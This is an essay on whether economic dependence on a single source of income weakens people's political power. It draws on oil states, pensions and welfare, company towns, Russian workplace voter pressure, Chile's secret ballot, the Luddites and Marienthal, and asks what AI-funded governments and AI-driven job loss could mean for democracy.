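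Haber and Menaldo also suspected that the causation might run the other way, and that bad governments rely more on oil because they fail to develop other industries. Ross replies that such governments deter the companies that look for oil. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as other countries do. If oil had no effect on politics, badly governed countries should therefore produce less of it. This is a good answer for measures of oil production, but a weaker one for the export measure Ross used in 2001, because poor countries export oil that richer ones would burn at home.

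### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all men and women from 1913, decades before it found its first major oil field in 1969. By then it had parties, unions and newspapers that could argue about how to spend the oil money, and a parliament with the power to decide. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes. Fuel exports were about 13% of Norway's GDP in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's share.

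Before oil, Kuwait's ruling Al Sabah family depended on merchants for customs duties and loans. When Sheikh Mubarak raised taxes in about 1910, some of the leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain, and he had to coax them back. After oil exports began in 1946, the family no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the government less accountable to the merchants. Many of them accepted a share of the new wealth and largely withdrew from politics, much as the theory of the rentier state predicts.

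But Kuwait then acquired an unusually strong parliament for a Gulf monarchy. Its 1962 constitution let elected members question ministers and vote them out of office. Kuwait's rulers, the emirs, shut the parliament in 1976 and again in 1986, but it eventually returned both times. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens worked for the state, and they still elected members who attacked the government.

The United Arab Emirates has comparable oil wealth but has never had a parliament as powerful as Kuwait's, so oil cannot explain the difference. Michael Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that the threat from Iraq explains it. Iraq claimed Kuwait when Kuwait became independent in 1961, and the ruling family wanted its citizens' support. The family needed that support again after Iraq invaded in 1990. If Herb is right, Kuwaitis had leverage because their rulers needed them to show that Kuwait was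 worth defending, not because of their work or taxes.

In May 2024 Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved Kuwait's parliament weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. No mass protests followed. Public salaries may have helped to prevent them, but there are other explanations. Some Kuwaitis were tired of years of deadlock between parliament and cabinet, and insulting the emir is a crime.

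The usual explanation for the difference between Norway and Kuwait is timing. Norway's parliament controlled the treasury before the oil money arrived, whereas Kuwait's had to win its powers from a ruling family that already had the money. Comparing two countries cannot prove this, since they also differed in wealth, schooling and neighbours. But the explanation fits the wider finding that oil mainly helps rulers who are already unaccountable.

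### Would income from AI have the same effect?

A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position to the government of an oil state. It could afford both generous payments to its people and a large police force.

However, AI income would usually go to companies first. Andersen and Ross found little sign of an oil curse while foreign companies kept most of the profits, which suggests that it matters a lot whether the money reaches the state. A government that depended on a handful of AI companies for its revenue would have to bargain with them, as kings once bargained with taxpayers, and the companies might gain the influence that citizens lost. We can't tell from Ross's tax data whether this would happen, because he counted personal and corporate taxes together. Governments of countries with no large AI companies might have little to hand out, because most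 of the profits would go abroad.

The oil research is also mostly about dictatorships. It shows that oil helps them last, while the fear about AI in Europe and North America is that democracies will decay. The evidence on whether oil weakens democracies is mixed. These studies therefore give much stronger support to the prediction that AI income would keep an existing autocracy in power than to the prediction that it would turn a democracy such as Canada into an autocracy.

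AI could do more damage than oil to the specialised jobs that may support democracy. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist whose theory Ross tested, argued that these jobs help to produce democracy because they get people used to thinking for themselves and give them bargaining power. In a smaller sample of about 75 countries, Ross found that those with a larger share of workers in industry tended to be more democratic, while school and college enrolment made no measurable difference. Oil may slow the growth of specialised jobs in countries that have few of them, but AI could remove such jobs from countries where they are common. If Inglehart is right, keeping people well educated would not fully make up for the loss.

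### American pensioners

In the United States, public pensions seem to have made older people more politically active, although the theory of the rentier state predicts that public money makes people passive. The political scientist Andrea Campbell studied Social Security, the national pension programme that Congress created in 1935, in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). In surveys from the 1950s, older Americans were not unusually active in politics. As their pensions grew over the following decades, they became more likely than younger people to vote, give money to campaigns and contact officials.

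Campbell argues that the programme itself caused much of this change. It gave older people more money and a strong interest in what Congress did, and it allowed them to retire, which left them time for politics. It also turned people who had little in common except their age into a group that politicians wanted to court and that organisations such as AARP, the largest American association for older people, could recruit. A public payment therefore made older people better able to organise, whereas Chaudhry thought oil money had destroyed that ability in the Middle East.

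Older Americans also became richer and better educated over this period, which would have made them more politically active anyway. Campbell's best answer to this objection is that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to take political action over Social Security, probably because they depended on it more. In most of politics, the rich take part more than the poor, so wealth and education cannot explain this pattern. Dependence on a public payment appears to have made these people more willing to speak up.

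Pensioners also influenced policy. In May 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration proposed a sharp cut in pensions for people who retired early. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the idea, a response few groups of any kind could get so quickly. Pensioners could not block every change, however. Congress trimmed future benefits two years later, when the programme was close to running out of money.

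Retired people cannot strike, and the army does not need them. Their influence shows that people can have political power without economic leverage of their own if they have votes and organisations and politicians fear losing their support. A whole population without work would find it harder to keep such influence. Pensioners paid into the programme during their careers, so they and most other Americans think they have earned the money. They also have working children and neighbours who expect to draw the same pension one day. If nobody worked, people receiving public payments would have no such allies.

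### When an official can stop the money

Joe Soss found that people can learn very different lessons from public payments, depending on how officials run them. For *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), he interviewed recipients of two American programmes. One was Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which gave cash mainly to poor single mothers until Congress replaced it in 1996. The other was Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays people who have worked but no longer can.

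Mothers in the first programme depended on caseworkers, who could summon them to the office, ask about their private lives and threaten to stop their benefits. Many told Soss that complaining was pointless and might bring punishment, so they kept quiet even when they thought an official was wrong. Disability recipients often had a long struggle to qualify, but after that the programme mostly paid them by fixed rules. They were more likely than the mothers to think the agency would respond if they raised a problem.

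Both groups applied these lessons to government in general. Mothers who had given up on the welfare office tended to think that other officials would not listen to them either. Soss also found in national survey data that recipients of family welfare were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, while recipients of disability insurance were not.

The two groups differed before they claimed a benefit. Disability recipients were generally older and had longer work records, and the mothers may already have had worse experiences of officials. Soss partly addresses this problem by comparing welfare mothers with one another. Those who had taken part in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children that parents help run, were more confident that they could influence government than those who had not. More confident mothers may have been more likely to join, so this evidence is not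 conclusive, but it suggests that poverty alone does not explain the other mothers' lower confidence.

Pettit's idea of non-domination fits these findings well. A mother whose caseworker is kind gets her money every month but still has to keep the caseworker happy, while a pensioner can shout at her congressman and get the same cheque as before. An employer's power to dismiss people can silence them in a similar way. People who receive public payments are safer when the law fixes who gets the money and how much, as it does for Alaska's oil dividend, and when no official can stop it out of dislike. But a rule protects people only as long as those who make the rules keep it in place. Since 2024, Kuwait's government has stripped tens of thousands of people of the citizenship on which most of its benefits depend.

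### What happens when people get $1,000 a month?

Campbell and Soss studied people who had become pensioners or welfare recipients for reasons that may also have affected their politics. An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the money. In the largest American trial of a guaranteed income, non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month, tax-free, for three years. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. According to *Key Findings*, a summary from OpenResearch, the organisation behind the trial, surveys have long shown that political attitudes and behaviour vary with income, but it was unclear whether the income itself causes the differences.

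David Broockman and co-authors report the trial's political results in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024). The money had no detectable effect on whether people took part in politics. In surveys, richer people are considerably more likely to vote, and the trial was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that difference would suggest. This is evidence against the theory that poorer people vote less simply because they lack money.

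The recipients' opinions hardly changed either. They did not become more conservative on economic questions, though richer people tend to be. Their trust in government and support for democracy stayed the same. They felt slightly warmer towards their own racial group, other racial groups and some politicians, which the researchers put down to a better mood. Some evidence also suggested that they came to see work as more important, and even to think the government should require it of people who claim benefits. The researchers planned their analysis of the political results in advance, in *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, which makes it less likely that they picked the results they liked.

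After three years and $36,000, recipients in the trial were about as politically active as the control group. This is evidence against the idea that people lose interest in politics as soon as somebody else pays their bills. It also gives little support to the hope that a guaranteed income would by itself give poor people a stronger voice. Besides money, Campbell's pensioners had a programme that politicians could threaten and organisations that told them when it was in danger.

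The source of the money may explain part of the difference. A charity was paying, so recipients had no reason to thank the government or to fear it. Government payments can affect how people vote. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito, 2011) compared households in Uruguay that had narrowly qualified for a government cash programme with households that had narrowly missed out. Those that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. This might mean that the government had bought their loyalty, or that voters were rewarding a government that had helped them, as they are supposed to do in a democracy.

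No trial of this kind can show what would happen in a society where almost everyone lived on payments from one source. The American recipients knew that their money would last for three years, even if they joined a protest. Many also had jobs or relatives with jobs. The people around them still worked and paid taxes, so the government needed the public as much as it had before the trial. If most of the country depended on one payment, whoever controlled it could threaten millions of people at once, and they would have few friends with an independent income to support them while they fought back.

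## Can people oppose an employer or a state that controls their livelihood?

In some places, one landowner or government already controls most people's livelihoods. A coal company may own the houses as well as the mines, and officials in a provincial Russian town may have influence over almost every employer. People in these places usually take fewer political risks than their grievances would lead an outsider to expect. But some have rebelled, and in Chile a new kind of ballot paper let farm workers vote against landlords who could still evict them.

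### A valley that one company owned

Clear Fork Valley lies in the Appalachian coalfield, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. A British-owned company, the American Association, bought most of its land in the late nineteenth century and leased it to mining firms. Many families rented their homes from the company or from a mining firm, so a miner who made trouble could lose his house along with his job. The valley's people stayed very poor while its coal made others rich. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa asked why they so rarely rebelled. He based his answer on a theory by Steven Lukes, which distinguishes three kinds of power.

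The simplest kind of power is the ability to win an open conflict. After wage cuts in 1931, miners in the area went on strike, and many joined the communist-led National Miners Union. Mine owners evicted and blacklisted strikers, and sheriff's deputies arrested organisers. When a group of writers brought food for the strikers in February 1932, local men drove the writers out of the county. The union also lost support after several of its local leaders learned that the communists were atheists and publicly renounced them, and by 1933 the owners had won.

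Powerful people can also keep a grievance from becoming a public issue. Coal companies paid little property tax, which left less money for schools and roads. A 1971 study found that nine companies owned about a third of the land in five Tennessee coal counties but paid less than 4% of the property tax. Most voters would have gained from taxing the companies more, yet candidates for county office did not campaign on the issue. Gaventa argued that the companies rarely had to defeat such demands, because people kept quiet when they expected to be punished for complaining.

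Lukes's third and most disputed kind of power is the power to shape what people want or think possible, so that they accept or even defend their situation. Gaventa saw signs of it in the miners' own union, the United Mine Workers. In 1969 a reformer ran against its president, Tony Boyle, and accused him of corruption and of neglecting the miners. Miners in the valley's union district had good reason to want a change, but they voted overwhelmingly for Boyle. Gaventa thought they had come to see reform as hopeless or disloyal because of repeated defeats and long dependence on the union's leaders.

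Some of those votes have a simpler explanation. Before the election, Boyle had raised miners' pensions from $115 to $150 a month, and retired miners could vote. Others may have feared losing their benefits. People who stay silent may be content, frightened or unable to imagine anything better, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. The political scientist James Scott similarly objected that researchers can miss resistance that poor people have good reason to hide, and argued that no system of power wins complete consent. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) called Scott's objection one of the most useful criticisms of his book.

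The valley's people did rebel when they had allies and information. In the early 1970s, residents of the Tennessee coal counties learned from research into land ownership how little tax the companies paid. A small group petitioned the state to tax the companies fairly and founded an organisation now called Statewide Organizing for Community eMpowerment. A similar group in Kentucky campaigned to stop companies from using old mineral deeds to strip-mine land without the owners' consent, and in 1988 about 82% of the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment to that effect. Other residents set up a community land trust, which gave some families homes that the company could not take away.

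Because mining employed far fewer people by then, the companies had fewer jobs to threaten, but a strike would also have hurt them less. Residents therefore relied more on petitions, lawsuits and votes. These victories did not end outside control of the land. When Gaventa looked at the valley again in 2018, it was still very poor, and its minerals seemed to have passed from British to American and then to Chinese owners.

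### A school director who founded a party

In *Capitalism, Democracy, and Economic Autonomy*, McMann (2006) compares two provinces in Russia, Samara and Ulyanovsk, with two in Kyrgyzstan, Osh and Naryn, after the fall of communism. She argues that when people decide whether to oppose the authorities, they consider their economic autonomy before anything else, by which she means their independence from the state. Someone may want democracy and know how to campaign for it, but still stay at home because an official could have them sacked.

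One man she interviewed in 1997 had founded a local branch of a political party, thinking that the end of Soviet rule had made opposition safe. Provincial authorities dismissed him from his job as a school director three times in six years. Other members faced similar trouble at work, and the branch shrank from 100 members to 12. The man could not find a job beyond the officials' reach, and his wife asked him to leave politics so he could feed the family. He and the other leaders dissolved the branch, although the party was thriving elsewhere in the country.

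Besides having activists dismissed, officials cut off their utilities, ended their leases and denied them equipment, according to a review by the legal scholar Bogusia Puchalska (2007), *Economic Autonomy and Democracy*. A shopkeeper who rented from the council might therefore be no safer than a teacher employed by the state.

McMann judged Samara more democratic than Ulyanovsk and Osh more democratic than Naryn. She also found Kyrgyzstan more democratic than Russia, although Russia was richer and theories based on economic development would predict the opposite. She argued that these differences arose because people in the more democratic places had more ways to make a living without the state. Her evidence came from 252 interviews, printed sources and observation. Puchalska complains that the book does not make clear how McMann used this material to rank the places. Four provinces are also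 too few to rule out other causes.

Puchalska also points out that the people who brought down communism nearly all worked for the state. Poland's Solidarity movement began in a state-owned shipyard in 1980 and soon had millions of members. This is strong evidence against McMann's claim that people will not engage in civic activity without economic autonomy. But a government that can easily replace one school director cannot sack millions of workers without stopping the economy. Fear of dismissal probably does most to deter the people who must act first, before there are enough protesters to hide among, and those who keep an organisation going after the protests end. McMann accepts that people may join a single protest without thinking much about their jobs.

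### State employees and the protests of 2011

People who work for the state may be scarce even in a large protest. In December 2011 tens of thousands of Russians began to protest against fraud in that month's parliamentary election. *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (Rosenfeld, 2017) examines who came by comparing surveys of protesters with data on the wider population. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers often compare patients who have a rare disease with people who do not, because a random sample of the population would include too few patients. The Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, conducted the protester surveys at four demonstrations in Moscow between late 2011 and early 2013.

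Professionals who worked for the state were significantly less likely to protest than professionals in private jobs, even after Rosenfeld accounted for differences in their political views. She estimates that another 90,000 people would have protested if the two groups had done so at the same rate. Many theories expect educated professionals like these to demand democracy. A growing middle class may therefore do little for democracy if the state employs most of it.

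It is less clear how much a state job changes what people believe. Rosenfeld (2020), in *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, used employment histories from 27 post-communist countries and concluded that state careers under autocracy reduce support for democracy. Yet in a Russian survey reported in The Conversation's *Backing Putin* (2019), 68% of state-sector workers and 69% of private-sector workers wanted the state to have more power over the economy and politics. State workers were somewhat more likely to trust the president (73% compared with 64%). If opinions differ this little, the gap in protest is more likely to come from what people stand to lose. *The Two-Pronged Middle Class* (2021) also warns against treating the middle class of such countries as a single group, because some of it descends from an older bourgeoisie that the state did not create.

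### Employers who deliver votes

Employers can also use workers' dependence to make them take part in politics. In a secretly filmed meeting before the 2011 election, the mayor of Novokuznetsk, an industrial city in Siberia, told the directors of its largest companies to persuade their workers to vote for the ruling party, United Russia. He said he wanted the elections to go properly so that they would not be "painful or uncomfortable".

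*Political Machines at Work* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, 2014) measured how common this was. In a survey of 922 firms in 15 regional capitals, 24% of managers said they had allowed some political activity at work. The figure includes some mild cases, such as endorsing a party or lending a candidate a room. In a separate national survey, 25% of employees said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted, and 11% said it had tried to influence which party they chose.

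People may be afraid to tell a stranger that their boss has threatened them, so Frye and colleagues also used a list experiment. They gave one group three harmless items, such as their job performance and the state of the Russian economy, and asked how many would affect their job security, pay or benefits in the next year. A second group got the same list plus "your decision to vote" in the election. People gave only a number, so nobody could tell which items they had in mind. The first group counted 1.76 items on average and the second 1.91. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference suggests about 15% of people thought their livelihood depended partly on whether they voted. Some of them may have expected a reward rather than a punishment.

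State-owned firms had a 38% predicted probability of campaigning among their workers, compared with 14% for other firms. Firms with about 600 employees were more than twice as likely to campaign as firms with 10. Campaigning was also more common among companies that sold to the government or received its support, and in heavy industry, whose mines and factories are hard to move out of officials' reach. Managers who supported United Russia were more likely to campaign. Electricity companies campaigned less than the researchers expected, possibly because a liberal politician had filled their management with people who shared his views.

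Workers' incomes made no clear difference to whether they reported pressure, although poor people are usually thought to be easier to control in this way. But firms that provided benefits such as housing, childcare or medical insurance were about 8 percentage points more likely to campaign among their workers. A worker with a company flat and a place in the company nursery has more to lose than one who gets only a wage, so the employer can threaten to take more away.

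### Are private employers any safer?

McMann sees private business as the main source of economic autonomy. Puchalska objects that low-paid workers with no union and no prospect of another job can be just as dependent on a private employer. She also cites a case from McMann's own book, in which businesspeople in Tolyatti, a city in Samara province, bought shares in two newspapers whose staff refused to work for them. The businesspeople had one editor beaten and another killed.

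The Russian data partly support Puchalska. In state enterprises, 30% of employees reported pressure to vote, compared with 22% in the private sector. The number of other jobs available seems to matter at least as much as who owns the firm. In towns that depended on one company or a linked group of companies, the predicted chance that a worker had faced pressure was 41%, compared with 20% elsewhere. When Frye and colleagues accounted for both company towns and state ownership, state ownership had no clear separate effect. But the two overlapped so much that this result cannot show ownership is unimportant.

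Many of Russia's private employers were also acting for the government, which could cancel their contracts or send in inspectors. Ten private firms give a worker little protection if the same official can ruin all of them. In Clear Fork Valley, by contrast, a private company and the mining firms that leased its land could make people afraid without any instructions from the government. People are safest when they can choose between several employers who do not answer to the same person. Puchalska is right that moving people from public to private jobs does not guarantee them that choice. McMann's point also holds, because people have no such choice in a country where the state is the only employer.

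### Chile's secret ballot

In Chile, private landlords controlled their workers' votes until a 1958 reform made it much harder to see how anyone had voted. The workers still depended on the same estates, so the reform is a good test of whether political rules can protect people who remain economically dependent.

Many of Chile's large farms relied on *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landlord's estate. *Land and Power* (2006), by Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, describes how landlords managed these workers' votes. Only people who could read and write could register to vote, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names. On election day the landlord took them to the polling station. Each party printed its own ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for a Socialist ballot. Landlords also watched who visited their workers' homes and could expel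 a worker at any time.

Baland and Robinson's theory explains why the threat of expulsion worked so well. A landlord cannot watch his workers all day, so he makes the job better than anything else they could find, and they work hard to keep it. He can then demand their votes as well. Most inquilino families probably thought they lived better on the estate than they would as migrant labourers or in the nitrate fields of the northern desert. Like the Russian workers with company flats, they were easier to threaten because they had something good to lose.

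The theory also explains why parties bought votes from landlords instead of from voters. Suppose a left-wing party will pay 10 pesos for a vote, and an independent farmer who prefers the left wants 3 pesos more to vote against it. A right-wing party must then pay him 13 pesos. If the same man were an inquilino, the right-wing party could get his vote by paying his landlord 10 pesos, because he would rather vote against his beliefs than lose his home. The landlord would keep the money. In practice, the payment could be a favour or a policy that helped landlords.

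From 1958 every voter received the same official ballot, which listed all the parties. Baland and Robinson compared the results of the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 municipalities, which they grouped by the number of inquilinos per registered voter.

| Municipalities | Right-wing vote in 1957 | Right-wing vote in 1965 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | 16.2 |
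| With more inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | 30.3 |

Before the reform, right-wing parties' vote share was 17 percentage points higher where inquilinos (tenant farm workers) were more common. The gap then fell to 2.9 points. In Colchagua, a province dominated by large estates, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

The reform did not cause all of this. The right lost 16 points even where there were few inquilinos, largely because the Christian Democrats, a reforming Catholic party, were growing quickly. The number of votes cast also more than doubled, so many of the voters in 1965 were new. The right's average vote across the municipalities fell slowly at first, from 40.7% in 1957 to 35.2% in 1961, three years after the reform, and then dropped to 17.4% in 1965. Secrecy let inquilinos change sides, but other parties still had to seek their support. The extra 14-point fall in areas with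 more inquilinos is a better guide to the reform's effect, although it shrinks in some of Baland and Robinson's stricter tests.

Land prices provide separate evidence that landowners controlled votes. If buyers had been paying for that control as well as for the land, estates should have lost value when it ended. A later study by Baland and Robinson, which the economist Marc Bellemare discusses in *Land and Politics*, found that the reform cut land prices by about 26% in the areas where inquilinos were most common.

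The inquilinos evidently had political preferences that they could not safely express, whereas Blackstone had thought that people without property had no will of their own. The Chilean case also helps with Gaventa's problem of how to interpret silence. If landlords had taught the inquilinos to want right-wing governments, hiding their votes would have done little to change how they voted. Much of their earlier obedience probably came from fear.

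### What a secret ballot leaves exposed

Ballots that are secret by law can still reveal how people voted. In nineteenth-century Germany, parties handed out their own ballots, and a poor man might be offered only the one his landlord supported. French ballots before 1913 often differed slightly in colour or thickness, which let officials work out who had voted for whom and tell local landlords and employers. Voters also have to believe their ballots are secret. Frye and colleagues found in 2012 that a third of Russian workers thought their employer might be able to discover how they had voted.

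Employers can check whether their staff voted even if they cannot see how they voted. Brunarska (2020), in *Socio-Economic Dependence on the State versus Voting Behaviour in Russia*, interviewed 33 local experts in two regions. In Tatarstan, managers telephoned staff to ask whether they had voted, or told them to report their number on the voters' list. One expert described a school director who might plead with teachers to vote because a low turnout could cost the school money. In survey data from 2004, Brunarska found that public employees and pensioners were more likely than others to vote, but she did not find good evidence that they were more likely to vote for the ruling party. The secret ballot may have let them choose a party freely but left them under pressure to vote. High turnout in such places is therefore weak evidence that people have political agency.

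Most political activity cannot be secret. A party needs named leaders, and a strike works only if the employer notices it. Baland and Robinson accept that employers can still threaten to dismiss union members and demonstrators after the vote becomes secret. A law against political dismissals may help if a worker can prove why her employer sacked her. In Chile, farm workers had almost no legal unions until a 1967 law made them much easier to form. Within about three years, more than 100,000 workers had joined a union.

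The inquilinos did not win the secret ballot by themselves. Historians have paid little attention to why Chile introduced it, but Baland and Robinson think the president, Carlos Ibáñez, was probably trying to break up a political system that favoured the traditional parties. He may also have owed the reform to allies who wanted rural votes. These politicians did not live on a landlord's estate, and they could gain from freeing the inquilinos.

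## What happens to workers' organisations when their trade disappears?

Chile's farm workers could build unions quickly after 1967 because landlords still needed people to work the land. Workers whose trade is disappearing have less to bargain with. English textile workers were in this position in the early nineteenth century, as were the people of an Austrian factory village in the 1930s. More recently, European unions have faced a milder form of this problem as robots have spread through manufacturing.

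### Who was hard to replace?

Yorkshire croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The work took years to learn, and a clumsy cropper could ruin an expensive piece of cloth. In 1802 croppers at Benjamin Gott's large mill in Leeds walked out because he had taken on two apprentices who were older than custom allowed. Croppers elsewhere backed them, and Gott gave way after a few months. Parliament had banned unions in 1799 and 1800, but the ban was hard to enforce against a small trade whose members knew one another and whose employers could not manage without them.

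Two machines threatened the croppers. The gig mill raised the surface of the cloth, and the shearing frame cut it. An old law restricted gig mills, but Parliament suspended it in 1803 and repealed it in 1809.

Framework knitters, known as stockingers, made stockings in the villages around Nottingham. Most rented their knitting frames by the week and owed the rent even when they had no work, as Randall explains in *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006). They had long accepted wide frames for making other goods, but they objected when hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, began using these frames to make cheap stockings, cut from flat cloth and sewn up at the back. Women and apprentices could do this work with little training, and the hosiers paid them less.

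Handloom weavers, who mostly wove cotton at home, had the weakest position, although for a time they were the best paid. New spinning machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful in the late eighteenth century, so merchants needed many more people to weave it. Weaving was easy to learn, and thousands took it up, including spinners whom the machines had put out of work. The number of handloom weavers in Britain grew from about 108,000 in 1788 to about 240,000 in 1820. Merchants could easily replace a weaver who refused a low price.

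### Petitions and machine-breaking

In May 1808 George Rose, a government minister, asked the House of Commons to let him introduce a bill setting minimum piece rates for cotton weavers. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Rose admitted that he did not believe in the idea and was proposing it because the weavers wanted it and their employers consented. Another MP, Davies Giddy, replied that high wages had already drawn too many people into weaving and that a minimum would attract more. Others warned that employers would dismiss their slower workers. Nobody defended the principle, and Rose withdrew the proposal.

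Lancashire weavers petitioned again the next year. Giddy urged the Commons to dismiss the petition at once, out of "lenity" to the weavers, arguing that they would waste less time and money if they gave up hope sooner. According to Hansard, the Commons thought this too harsh and left the petition on the table, which helped the weavers no more than dismissal would have.

Stockingers could also put pressure on their employers by disabling or breaking frames. The trade was spread across dozens of villages, which made the frames as hard to guard as a strike was to organise. In early 1811 stockingers in the village of Arnold removed a small part from the frames they objected to, which stopped them working without doing lasting damage. When the hosiers refused to compromise, a crowd broke fifty frames there on 11 March. About two weeks later, the hosiers condemned the attacks and recommended that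 the trade go back to the old prices for properly made stockings. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this method "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase that Binfield quotes in *Writings of the Luddites* (2004).

The agreement broke down in the autumn, as trade got worse and hosiers used more wide frames. Stockingers began a new wave of attacks in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. By early 1812, croppers in Yorkshire and weavers around Manchester were breaking machines too. The Manchester machines were in large factories, so the attackers needed large crowds, which they often found in food riots.

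Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death, although Lord Byron spoke against the bill, and the government sent 12,000 troops to the affected areas, according to Grace's Guide. Magistrates also used spies. The Victorian Web quotes the MP Samuel Whitbread, who told the Commons that ten of the men at a meeting near Manchester were spies who had incited the others. In Yorkshire, Luddites failed to capture a fortified mill and then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

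Binfield thinks the attacks stopped partly because of this repression, but also because food became cheaper, some employers made concessions, and the government lifted wartime trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets. Machine-breaking had won stockingers a few months of better prices, but it could not save the croppers, because the shearing frame did the work that had made them hard to replace. In an 1817 petition, they reported that about a third of Yorkshire's 3,378 croppers had no work at all.

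### The weavers' long decline

Handloom weavers earned about 240 old pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, as Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Cotton factory workers earned a little over 120 pence in both years, so the weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. By 1830 weavers earned 75 pence a week, often working 14 to 16 hours a day.

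Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures suggest that the power loom, which wove cloth by machine in factories, did not cause most of the early fall, though they mainly blame it. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, and the first ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Giddy was probably right that too many people had taken up weaving. By the time power looms became much faster and more common in the 1820s, the weavers had already lost most of their bargaining power. Workers can therefore lose leverage before a machine takes their own jobs, because people who have lost other jobs compete with them.

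Weavers also had few other jobs to go to. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but then stopped, probably because the growing weaving trade took in the people who had lost work. No trade did the same for the weavers. Factories hired mostly women and children to mind the power looms, since they could pay them less and control them more easily. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline, because at home they had chosen their own hours and worked alongside their families.

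### From wages to votes

As Parliament kept refusing to protect their wages, weavers increasingly demanded parliamentary reform. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and Manchester had no MP of its own. In August 1819 about 60,000 people, many of them from weaving families, gathered in Manchester to call for reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*.

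Hansard records that the weavers of Stockport asked again for a legal minimum wage in 1823 and complained that machines were taking their work. Many weavers also joined the Chartists, who from 1838 demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot and four other reforms of Parliament. The weaving districts of Lancashire and Yorkshire were among the movement's strongholds. More than three million people signed the Chartist petition of 1842, but the Commons voted by 287 to 49 not to hear the petitioners.

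Loss of leverage was only one reason for this turn to politics. Radicals had been demanding a wider vote since before the power loom, and many Chartists had jobs in factories. In August 1842, strikers across Lancashire stopped the mills by pulling the plugs from the steam boilers, and many called for the Charter as well as better pay. The strike failed, but it showed that factories had given a new group of workers the power to halt production, which the handloom weavers lacked.

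Factory workers also had more success in Parliament. In the 1840s one MP presented petitions on the same occasion from factory workers, who wanted a ten-hour day, and from more than 3,000 silk handloom weavers, who wanted a law to protect their labour, according to a newspaper report in NCSE, an archive of nineteenth-century periodicals. In 1847 Parliament set a ten-hour limit for women and young people in textile factories, but it never passed the law the weavers wanted. The factory workers' leverage does not fully explain the difference, because they also had support from people shocked by child labour and from landowning MPs who resented the mill owners.

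Even in the cotton factories, real pay hardly rose until about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers then began to gain because railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, more men got the vote, and unions became free to bargain. Most of these gains came too late for the handloom weavers. A weaver who was 20 when the Commons rejected the minimum wage in 1808 would have been 79 in 1867, when many working men in towns first got the vote.

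The weavers' protests may still have helped to win that vote, if elites extended it because they feared unrest, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue. But workers whom employers needed, such as engineers, miners and spinners, did much of the later bargaining. If AI took over most kinds of work, there might be no such group to campaign for the people it had replaced.

### A village after its factory closed

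Marienthal, an Austrian village about twenty miles from Vienna, grew up around a textile factory. The factory closed in 1929–30, and by the end of 1931 three-quarters of the village's 478 families depended on unemployment payments. Before the closure, Marienthal had a theatre club, a workers' library and active political parties.

Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) reports what their team found in the village between late 1931 and May 1932. The team kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day, and collected figures from the library, newspapers and clubs. The researchers also handed out clothes, ran a free clinic and taught classes, so that none of them would be there only to watch.

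People in Marienthal were withdrawing from public life, although many Marxists at the time expected mass unemployment to bring revolution. Many of the researchers were socialists, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020).

| Activity in Marienthal | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans | 1929–1931 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper | 1927–1930 | −60% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–1931 | −33% |
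| Members of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927–1931 | −52% |
| Members of the German nationalist glee club | 1927–1931 | −62% |
| Members of the Workers' Cycling Club | 1927–1931 | none |
| Members of the Social Democratic cremation society | 1927–1931 | +19% |

Cost does not explain most of these losses. The library had stopped charging for loans and had recently added to its stock, and clubs had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. The main Social Democratic newspaper cost the unemployed less than half as much as a lighter paper with the same politics, yet the lighter paper lost only 27% of its subscribers. The organisations that kept their members tended to save them money. The cycling club helped with insurance, and the cremation society spared families a large bill after a death.

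The men had plenty of time for politics, but the 80 or so who went to the Workers' Club on an average day mostly played cards and chess. When the researchers watched people walking along the main street, 39 of the 68 men stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of the 32 women, who still had homes to run. One man who accounted for his day hour by hour could write only "In the meantime midday comes around" for part of the morning. A metalworker in Vienna, whose day the researchers recorded for comparison, worked a full shift and went to a party meeting that evening.

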